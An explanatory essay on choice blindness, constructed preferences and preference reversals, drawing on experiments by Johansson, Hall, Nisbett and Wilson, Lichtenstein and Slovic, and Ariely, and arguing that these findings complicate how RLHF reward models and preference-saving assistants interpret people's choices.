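# Choice blindness and constructed preferences as a problem for AI systems that ask people what they want

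## What it means to ask people what they want

Choice blindness is a person's failure to notice that their choice or answer has been switched for another. In experiments, psychologists ask someone to pick one of two options, secretly replace the pick with the other option, and ask the person to explain the choice. Many people accept the replacement and defend it. According to an older and larger body of research on constructed preferences, people often form an answer when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, instead of recalling a preference they already had. Both findings matter for artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots on people's stated preferences, and some AI assistants ask users what they want and act on the answers.

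Suppose an assistant has to write an email turning down an invitation, and it shows its user two drafts. Draft A is three lines long and gives no reason. Draft B is a full paragraph that apologises and proposes another date. The user glances at both and clicks A. The assistant saves a note, "prefers short, direct emails", and never asks again. For the next eight months it writes that way to clients, relatives, and a colleague whose father has just died.

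The user may like short emails, or might have clicked B if asked which draft the recipient would prefer. They may also have had no view and clicked the option nearest the cursor because they were in a hurry. The saved note is the same in all these cases.

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what someone wants, such as a question, a survey, a rating, or a choice between options. The choice between the two drafts is a very small example, and the training of most chatbots includes a much larger one.

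### How clicks become a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to build a model of what people prefer, then trains the AI system by having it try out answers and scoring them with that model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the idea could work with modern neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of the program attempting it. They spent three to five seconds on the average pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers excluded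 the pair from the data. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the early standard recipe for training language models with human feedback. Developers first tune a raw text predictor on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers. Then raters, people paid to compare or score AI responses, choose between pairs of responses to many thousands of prompts (33,000 for OpenAI's InstructGPT). The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a single number to predict which one people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its responses score highly, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much.

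Developers collect preferences in different ways. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two completions and let them pick one, while other products offer a thumbs up or down. Some early work gave raters an eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". That scale has no midpoint, so a rater with no opinion must still lean one way. The developers then reduced the eight steps to A or B for training. Lambert adds that nobody has studied very well how small changes in the interface affect the way people use it.

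Training recipes have since grown longer. Much of the training of reasoning models now relies on answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem. Training still uses human choices too. For example, the last stage of training for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 combines checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

### The formula and what it assumes

Most reward models use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Give response A the score rA and response B the score rB. The probability that a person prefers A is then

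P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is ahead by 0.85, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1/1.43 is about 70%. A lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring the gap from the raters' choices. Suppose 100 raters compare two responses and 70 choose A. The gap that makes those choices most probable is the logarithm of 70/30, which is 0.85 again. In practice the reward model is trained on many pairs, often with one judgment each. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 0.85, the penalty is 0.36 when the rater picks A and 1.20 when the rater picks B. The trained model can then score responses that no one has rated.

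As a correction, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the better clip is. Under that assumption, the same 70 votes imply a gap of about 0.96. The estimate changes, but they still assumed that a true score exists and that the answers scatter around it.

In Lambert's statement of the model, each item has a "latent strength" and people's choices are a "noisy reflection" of it. The important assumption is that a preference exists before the question and the answer reveals it with some error. The formula also has no term for how the question was asked. Wording, order, the scale and the other options on the screen are all frames, features of the question that should not affect the answer but may. Theories of rational choice likewise require procedure invariance, which means that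 the method of asking should not change which option a person prefers.

Christiano and colleagues could check the results of most of their experiments because the games and robot tasks came with a real score, which they had hidden from the learning program. The two email drafts have no such score, so if the user's click did not reflect a preference, the mistake can't be found that way.

### Three readings of the same answer

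The psychologist Paul Slovic opens his review of this research, *The Construction of Preference* (1995), with a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires explaining how they call pitches. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler match each umpire to a view of what people want. On the first view, values exist, like body temperature, and people report them with some bias. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, asking people about a value creates it. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted the third view, and Slovic agrees in his review.

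Standard RLHF treats a person's answer as an imperfect report of a preference they already have. The rival view is that people construct the preference when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A third possibility is that the person has no opinion and answers only because an answer is expected. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

Now return to the 100 people of whom 70 chose draft A.

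If 100 people choose between A and B and 30 click B, each of them may still mildly prefer A, with passing distraction producing the 30 clicks for B. This is the Bradley-Terry interpretation, in which A's score is 0.85 higher than B's for everyone.

Or perhaps none of them had ever weighed brevity against warmth, and the question "Which do you prefer?", on a crowded screen, led 70 of them to think of length and 30 to think of tone. If the question had been "Which would you rather receive?", the split might have been reversed. Each person would still have had a real reason for their click, but the question would have prompted that reason.

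Or perhaps hardly anyone cared. If draft A was always on the right, a habit of choosing the right-hand item could produce 70 clicks by itself. A careful developer shuffles the positions, so people with no preference should then give A 50 clicks. But shuffling doesn't remove cues in the response itself, and Lambert lists several that are known to sway raters, including its opening words, length and formatting. A mixture could also produce 70 clicks, if 40 people really wanted A and the other 60 had no opinion and split evenly.

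A reward model fitted to this pair learns a gap of 0.85 every time.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this matters, though not in every case. They accept that if a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, one can reasonably call that a weak preference and train on it. They also expect the standard assumption to hold where one response is clearly better than the other. They worry about judgments that depend on values or vague criteria, such as whether a reply is harmful or appropriate. In those cases, the same 75% could come from people with no view, or from a surface feature of the wording that the model shouldn't learn.

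Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better noise model would not be enough. They acknowledge that tools exist for estimating separate error rates for each rater and each item, but say that a single noise term cannot distinguish a non-attitude, which contains no information about a person's values, from a constructed preference, which contains some provided that the frame stays fixed. This seems right, and the email case shows why. The click on A may have been a good answer to a question about turning down invitations. The harm came from applying it to a letter of condolence, where the user would have had other things in mind.

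Lambert mentions in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some behavioural economists go further and doubt whether preferences exist at all, except as a convenient tool for getting at habits, duties and social norms. The argument here requires only that some answers reflect a preference the person already had, that others do not, and that the two kinds look alike in the data.

### Why asking for reasons does not settle it

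The classic evidence against relying on people's explanations of their choices comes from a small study that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passersby in a store, under the guise of a consumer survey, which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality.

People strongly favoured the pairs on the right. Wilson and Nisbett published the shares a year later, and *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives them as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. The two right-hand pairs together took 71% of the choices, about the same majority as draft A, although the pairs were identical.

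Nisbett and Wilson then asked people for the reasons behind their choices. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. The items did not differ in quality, so any difference in quality that people cited could not have been the real reason. Sincerely giving such reasons is called confabulation.

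Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly make someone choose such a thing, not by inspecting the process that led to it. In another of their studies, students memorised word pairs, some of which the researchers had picked to prompt particular answers later. "Ocean–moon", for example, should make "Tide" a more likely answer when students are asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the prompted answers doubled from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students explained that it was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. These reasons may all be true, but they would have been equally true of students who had never seen the word pairs.

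The stockings study has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson list. People may have suspected that position affected their choice and denied it to avoid looking foolish, and position may have been only one of several causes. A philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that sceptics about introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On that view, a shopper could be well aware of comparing the pairs and settling on one without knowing what caused the choice. That may be a sound defence of introspection, but it is little help to a developer, who needs to know the causes.

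The pull to the right varies between studies. Nakajima and colleagues found it among Japanese cafeteria customers and supermarket shoppers, but an earlier American supermarket study found a pull to the middle, and some studies of shop shelves found no horizontal effect. In one experiment, Nakajima's group wrapped a blood-pressure cuff around one of each participant's arms, which determined the hand they used. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63% from the leftmost. Position can therefore matter a great deal, but which position people favor may depend on something as trivial as which hand is free.

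### Four tests

If neither a person's answer nor their reasons for it can distinguish between the three readings, more revealing evidence has to come from changing the conditions, and four procedures do this.

One check is to ask again later, with the options in a new order. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. If these are firm preferences, almost everyone will repeat their answer. If each person instead has a 70% chance of choosing A each time, the chance of the same answer twice is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. People who answer at random will match themselves 50% of the time. Separating 58% from 50% with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 300 repeated questions, so a single repeat from one user is very weak evidence of a preference.

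Another test is to reword the question while keeping its meaning. A latent preference should survive the change, but a constructed one may not. Non-attitudes can also shift, if people with no opinion respond to cues in the new wording. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes constructed preferences and non-attitudes hard to tell apart, so they decide by whether the material gave a person anything to have a preference about. They also point out that neither repeating nor rewording a question reveals when raters consistently interpret it in different ways. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean comforting will both look consistent while measuring different things.

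The experimenter can also run a swap trial, secretly replacing the participant's choice or answer with another and presenting it as the participant's own. The non-detection rate is the share of swap trials in which the participant neither objects nor corrects the answer. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first choice blindness result, using photographs, in 2005, and researchers have since tried the method on people who compare AI responses. Someone with a firm preference should protest if told they chose the opposite. Silence is harder to interpret, since it may come from a weak preference, a poor memory or politeness.

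The remaining test compares people who were asked with people who never were. It checks the part of the assumption that the other tests address least directly, that asking leaves the preference unchanged. The researcher randomly assigns people to answer the question or skip it, and later observes both groups. Any difference between the groups is the elicitation effect, the change in later answers or behaviour that the asking caused. The developer of the email assistant could easily run this test by showing the two drafts to a random half of new users and, some months later, comparing the emails that the two halves write on their own.

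## People who defend a photograph or a jam they did not choose

A swap trial works only if the participant doesn't see the swap, so Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, the cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden who introduced the method, learned a stage technique from a magician. The technique, called black art, hides a black object against a black background. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), explains how they used it.

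The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, one in each hand, and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. A second card showing the other woman was hidden behind each photograph. On a swap trial, the experimenter then laid the cards face down on a black table and slid across the card that had been hidden behind the chosen photograph. The chosen photograph stayed behind, its black back blending into the tabletop, until the experimenter's sleeve swept it out of sight. About two seconds after the cards went down, the participant picked up a picture of the woman they had rejected and explained why they had chosen her.

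### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested 120 people this way in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). Each person saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. Participants knew they would sometimes have to give reasons for their choice, but not when. The experimenter asked for reasons on all three swap trials and on three ordinary ones. Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter fumbled it, which left 118 people and 354 swap trials.

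The researchers varied viewing time and the similarity of the swapped faces between groups. People had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to look at each pair. Half the groups got swaps between fairly similar faces, which independent raters had scored at 5.7 on a ten-point similarity scale, and the other half got swaps between less similar faces, scored at 3.4.

In 46 of the 354 swap trials (13%), participants gave some sign of noticing at the time. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, the rate was at most 27%.

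After the last pair, an interviewer asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd. That question alone would have added only one detection. The interviewer then explained the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped pictures. The researchers counted correct picks as detections even when the person also picked unswapped faces. This generous count raised the detection rate to at most 26%.

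Some of the 26% are probably lucky guesses, but Johansson and colleagues accept that they would have recorded more detections by asking on each trial whether the picture had changed, and that most people would have spotted the swaps at once if told to look for them. The 74% therefore describes people who have no reason to be suspicious. People who catch one swap start watching for the next, so the detection rate fell further when the researchers discarded every trial after a person's first detection. In an earlier computer version with five swaps among 30 pairs, the same correction lowered detection from 32% to 20%.

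People detected no more swaps after looking for five seconds than after two, but they detected more with unlimited time. Age, sex and the similarity of the faces made no difference. The researchers took the similarity result as a sign that the effect is robust, but that may be reading too much into it. Each of the six combinations of time and similarity had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and similarity did matter in the supermarket study described below.

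Before revealing the trick, the interviewer described the experiment as a hypothetical and asked people who had noticed nothing whether they would have caught such a swap. 84% said yes, which the researchers call "choice blindness blindness". It suggests that people's confidence in a choice poorly predicts whether they would notice if someone changed it.

### Reasons for the wrong face

Nisbett and Wilson could show that shoppers as a group were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, but not which shoppers were wrong. In a swap trial, the experimenter knows which face each person picked, so they can identify individual cases.

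Some participants gave reasons that fit only the face they were handed, not the one they had chosen. One who had picked a dark-haired woman explained, "I chose her because I love blondes," which is plainly confabulation. Other reasons described the original choice. One participant, now holding a picture of a solemn face, said, "I chose her because she smiled." Often the reason, such as her nose or personality, could have applied to either woman.

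Johansson and colleagues expected people to sound different when explaining a choice they had not made. Raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which kind of trial it came from. The scores did not differ between swap trials and ordinary ones, and neither did the length of the explanations, the amount of laughter, or how often people could give no reason. The only difference was that people on swap trials questioned their own motives more often, though in only 5% of those explanations.

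In a follow-up experiment, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked much harder for differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. They repeated the card trick with 80 new people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. In half the design, the experimenter simply asked for reasons, and people gave about 20 words on average. In the other half, the experimenter nodded and asked "what else?" for up to a minute, which raised the average to 97 words. After excluding detected swaps and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 ordinary explanations and 163 from swap trials. They compared about 30 features of the language, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses longer than half a second, pronouns that tend to be rarer in lies, and sentence complexity.

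Two features differed, both only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words on ordinary trials and 7.8% on swap trials, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Both differences are what one would expect if people had less to say about a face they hadn't chosen and liked it less. But with 30 features and two lengths, chance alone should produce a couple of differences like these, and neither appeared in the 2005 explanations. A statistical comparison of overall meaning also found no difference.

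Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, as Johansson and colleagues acknowledge. Their best evidence that the methods were not simply too insensitive is that they did find more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations. A bigger problem is that the swap-trial explanations come only from people who hadn't noticed the swap, and people who found the wrong face hard to justify may have been the ones who spoke up. The comparison therefore shows that people who accept a swap explain it much as they explain their real choices, but it can't show how people in general would explain one.

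In the 2005 paper, the researchers raise what they call a radical reading of the likeness between explanations of real and swapped choices. They suggest that perhaps people confabulate their ordinary explanations too, and that truthful reporting is what needs proof. James Moore and Patrick Haggard, two neuroscientists who commented on the 2006 paper, agree that people may explain both kinds of choice by the same process, but they question how far to extend the conclusion.

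Suppose people always explain a choice by looking at the picture in their hand and naming what is nice about it. On ordinary trials, their reasons would fit the face they chose, and some would happen to be the real ones. These explanations would sound like the ones from swap trials. But the two would also sound alike if people remembered their real reasons on ordinary trials and invented reasons on swap trials, because most praise of a face is about the eyes, hair or mouth. The style of the explanations therefore can't show which account is right. Only their content could, and nobody has an independent record of people's real reasons on ordinary trials to check it against.

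### Jam and tea in a supermarket

People choosing between photographs of strangers have little at stake and little practice in describing what they like. For their next test, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010, *Magic at the marketplace*) set up a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund and posed as consultants checking the quality of the store's jam and tea. They tested 180 shoppers, aged 16 to 80.

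Each trick jar was two small containers glued bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end and a paper wrapper hiding the join. One jar held the two jams being compared, one at each end, and a second jar held the same two jams the other way up.

A shopper tasted from the first jar and rated the jam from 1 to 10. While one experimenter took down the rating, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar over. They did the same with the second jar. The shopper then said which jam they preferred, tasted it again, and explained the choice. Because both jars were now upside down, this second taste came from the jam they had rejected. Each shopper also did a tea test by smell, and the experimenters swapped either the jam or the tea, never both.

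The results for jam and tea were similar. Shoppers objected on the spot in about 14% of the swap trials, and in another 6% or 7% they said at the end that they had noticed. The researchers also counted a looser kind of detection, in which the shopper remarked that the second sample tasted or smelled different, perhaps stronger or sweeter, without realising that it was the other product. This happened in about 12% of trials, bringing total detection to 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea.

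Whether the 12% count as detections depends on the purpose. They are fair evidence that these shoppers' senses registered something, but the shoppers still accepted the sample as their choice, so they belong with the non-detections. That makes the non-detection rate about 79% for both products.

To make the swaps easier to notice, the researchers included the most dissimilar pairs they could find in local shops. One paired cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, and another paired mango tea with a tea that smelled of Pernod, the aniseed spirit. Shoppers detected these swaps significantly more often than swaps between the most similar pairs, which were blackcurrant with blueberry jam and apple pie with honey tea. Yet they objected on the spot in no more than a fifth of the trials with the most dissimilar flavours, and they detected the swap in less than half even by the loosest measure.

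The shoppers thought they could taste the difference between the two samples, even though the obvious explanation for a missed swap is that they couldn't. Asked afterwards how easy it was to tell the samples apart, they averaged 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Shoppers who had missed a swap were as confident in their choice as shoppers whose samples hadn't been swapped. They also rated the samples about as easy to tell apart, although this is less certain for tea, where the difference between the two groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Johansson had counted that difference as real when he summarized the experiment in his thesis four years earlier.

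Shoppers may also have missed the swaps because they didn't care enough to pay attention. Hall and colleagues promised half of them a jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting this to sharpen attention and raise detection. The gift made no difference for jam, and for tea it cut detection from 46.3% to 19.6%. The researchers suggest that the gift may have made people more obliging and less willing to complain, but they think it more likely that some people without a gift claimed to have noticed swaps they had missed. The better estimate of detection for tea is nearer a half if the first explanation is right, and nearer a fifth if the second is.

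Choosing a free jar of jam is also a low-stakes decision. Hall and colleagues agree that anyone would notice being given the wrong spouse at the altar, and say that choices between these two extremes remain to be explored. Most of the questions that AI developers ask raters and users have stakes closer to those of choosing jam.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The researchers' conclusions go further than their observations. Writing for a general audience in New Scientist (2009), Hall and Johansson described participants as "blind to the mismatch" in 75% of trials. In the supermarket paper, Hall and colleagues argue that if people accept the reverse of their decision as what they wanted, the outcome of a choice cannot "simply reveal an underlying preference". They observed that most people did not object when they received the wrong item, and that some of those who explained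 their choice of face based the explanation on the photograph they had been handed. The evidence about reasons comes from the experiments with faces, because the supermarket paper doesn't compare the shoppers' reasons.

These experiments directly show only that people monitor their choices weakly. Readers often also take them to show that people have poor access to their reasons and that they had no preference in the first place, but those are separate claims.

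Many models of deliberate action include monitoring, which compares the outcome with the prior intention and detects any mismatch. On most swap trials, participants reported no mismatch, though some may have noticed one and kept quiet. Johansson suggests that the comparison may cover only the movement. The participant pointed at the card on the right, and a card arrived from the right, so nothing seemed amiss. A later experiment by his group fits this suggestion. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect movement.

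Weak monitoring is enough to matter for an assistant that saves preferences. Suppose it recorded the wrong draft from the email example and then displayed "You prefer long, warm emails. Is that right?" If the user didn't correct it, or even explained fluently why they like warm emails, that would be weak evidence that the saved preference was right.

The claim about access to reasons is harder to establish. The participant who said "I love blondes" was plainly wrong about what had guided the choice, but the experimenter had first led this person to believe they had picked the blonde. Someone might know while pointing that dark hair attracted them, then lose that reason two seconds later when holding a blonde's picture. Johansson argues that even such a quick loss is a problem, because some psychologists hold that people can accurately report their thoughts if asked within five or ten seconds,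 and his participants answered well within that time. That is a fair objection to relying on explanations given after a choice, but it doesn't show how much people know about their reasons when nobody has deceived them. The participant who remembered the smile shows that some of the original reason can survive even after a deception.

The claim that the participants had no preference is the most important one for reward models, because it would mean that the original choice was not worth recording. The swap trial is the wrong way to test this claim. To object, a shopper has to remember what the chosen jam tasted like and compare it with the new spoonful. Someone who doesn't care about jam can do that, and say that this one is grapefruit and the other was apple. Someone who strongly prefers apple may fail to do it because they are busy thinking of something to say to the experimenter. So whether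 a shopper objects doesn't establish whether they had a preference.

People are probably more likely to detect a swap when their preference is stronger. Shoppers who rated the two jams further apart detected the swap more often, but there was no such relation for tea.

Johansson leans towards the view that participants had no definite preference, or at least no definite intention. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that people work out their own beliefs and desires largely as they work out other people's, by finding a sensible interpretation of what they do. On this account, participants see themselves holding a card, conclude that they must have wanted it, and explain why. Some process in the brain did favour one face, but it may never have produced anything like a stated reason. Johansson says it would be silly to claim that his experiments refuted the opposing view, and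 he accepts that people can deliberate consciously and remember some of what they told themselves.

His account fits the results, but so does a simpler one, in which people have ordinary preferences and seldom check that they got what they asked for. Hall and colleagues' statement about outcomes and preferences is right about the jar the shopper ends up with, which is weak evidence of what they wanted. The original pick may be better evidence, because the shopper based it on what they had tasted before the experimenter turned the jars over. To find out whether that pick reflected a settled preference, a researcher would have to repeat or reword the question.

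## Bets that people choose one way and price the other way

Researchers can put the same options to the same person in two ways, quite openly, and see whether the answers agree. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, did this with pairs of bets like these:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

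The expected value of a bet is its average payoff over many plays. For the safe bet it is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and for the long shot it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. Cautious people should prefer the safe bet, and people who enjoy a gamble should prefer the long shot. But procedure invariance implies that each person should favour the same bet whether they choose between them or put a price on each.

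In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they set depended mostly on the amounts of money. They therefore expected many people to choose the safe bet but ask more money for the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal.

### How often people reverse

In the main experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Nobody actually gambled. The answers for the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic report in detail divide as follows:

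| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then priced the long shot higher. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

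Indifference doesn't explain these reversals. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When they chose the safe bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't.

Random error is the more important alternative, because the Bradley-Terry model treats inconsistent answers as noise around a true preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple model of this kind. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet. Assume that students report the opposite of their true preference at some fixed rate when choosing, and at another fixed rate when pricing. Call the four cells of the table a, b, c and d, reading across each row in turn. The two error rates then cancel out of the algebra, leaving

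p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The table's figures give a value of about 0.29 for p(1 − p), which can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. True preferences plus random error of this kind therefore could not have produced these answers. Assuming that pricing errors mostly favour long shots could make the model fit, but then the error would depend on the method of asking, which the model was supposed to rule out.

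The wording of the price question matters too. When another group named the most they would pay to play each bet, instead of the least they would accept for it, people who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 51% of the time, and the opposite reversal rose to 27%. Sellers priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value on average, while buyers did not overprice them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to make people as careful as possible. They ran 14 students one at a time, with a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each student saw every pair of bets three times, and before the final choice the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. To make the selling prices binding, the wheel generated a random offer, and the student sold the bet if the offer matched or beat their price, and otherwise played it. People do best under this rule by naming what the bet is worth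 to them, because a higher price may make them miss a good offer and a lower one may make them sell too cheaply. Students still priced the other bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

The experimenter interviewed 11 of these students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. If they resisted, he showed them how he could exploit them. A student might price the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but prefer to play the safe bet. The experimenter could sell the student the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. The student would be $2 poorer and hold no bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after seeing this "money pump". The other two insisted that their original answers showed their true feelings. One student said the long shot's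 value had changed when it was priced alone because "it wasn't being compared with something".

College students may be unusual gamblers, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1973). In one typical pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, or $2.25. Casino patrons chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher price on the long shot.

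Economists had reason to hope that the result was a mistake, since their theories assume that people have consistent preferences. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly when psychologists run the study. The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott paid people according to their answers, allowed them to say that they were indifferent, checked for bargaining tactics, and had economists run the sessions. Other economists raised the payoffs or put the cash on the desk in front of the participant and, according to Slovic, still found substantial numbers of reversals.

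### Why the method changes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic's original explanation was that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward for everything else, usually by too little. This hardly matters for the safe bet, since a near-certain $4 is worth nearly $4. The long shot needs a large cut from $16, so people overprice it. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the probabilities and prizes directly.

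Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later tested what causes the reversals. In their test, the student who prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6 is offered a sure $5 against each bet. If the student takes the $5 over the long shot, the price of $6 was too high. If the student takes the safe bet over the $5, the price of $4 was too low. Otherwise, the student prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, so the choices are circular. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The rest came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

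"Overpricing" means only that the price is higher than the person's choices imply. Slovic warns against reading the term to mean that the choices show the true preference and the price is biased, since the bias could equally lie in the choices.

Two principles account for much of the mismatch. One is compatibility, which means that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so dollar prizes weigh heavily when people set prices. When Slovic and others replaced the money with prizes such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility also matters when there is no risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, yet 75% set a higher cash price on the later one.

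The other principle is prominence. When people choose, they lean towards the option that is better on the most important attribute, perhaps because that is easy to justify. When they have to work out what would make two options equal, they pay more attention to the trade-off. In one of Slovic's examples, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less for each life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make them equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

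A reward model trained on choices could therefore learn different values from one trained on scores, even with the same raters and the same responses. Suppose one chatbot answer is more accurate, the other is much easier to follow, and raters consider accuracy more important. Prominence should then favour the accurate answer in a direct comparison, while separate scores might give clarity more weight. Judging options one at a time can also hide information. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) cites a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the one without the conviction, presumably because they couldn't tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw both together favoured the one who would bring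 5,000 jobs.

In his 1995 review, Slovic says the strategies people use to construct a preference include starting from a number and adjusting it, and relying on the most important attribute. He applies this idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, like jobs, homes and surgical treatments, and does not claim that people construct a routine preference, such as coffee over tea, every morning.

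### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

People can be very consistent about preferences they construct. Ariely and his co-authors found this consistency in values that started from a meaningless number.

"Coherent Arbitrariness" (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment with 55 business students and six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their US social security number and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. Then they stated the most they would pay. A random procedure decided which answer counted, and the purchases were real. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and students in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more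 for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of prices they would accept. Suppose a student whose digits are 25 would consider anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one. Asked whether they would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, the student could answer either way and happens to say yes. To be consistent, the student must then value the better wine at more than $25. The student's later prices will be in a sensible order, but they will all depend on a first answer that could easily have been no.

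The same thing happened when people knew what they were pricing. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant high-pitched noise through headphones. Some then said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When they later named the payment they would actually require, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

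The first number also had more influence than later ones. One group heard three different noises, paired with hypothetical payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and another group got the payments in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three numbers. The group that began with 90 cents asked for 63 cents, while the group that began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, even though it had just considered 90.

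When Ariely and colleagues asked participants to rank the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the arbitrary number did not affect the ranking, so these results do not mean that people had no preferences about the noise. The number changed the rate at which people traded the noise for other things, and not only for money. In a version with no payments, people who had first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to a vinegary drink would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, while people who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

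This weakens the test of asking again later, since people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. If the email assistant's user keeps clicking the short draft, they may like short emails, or they may be repeating the choice they made on the first day.

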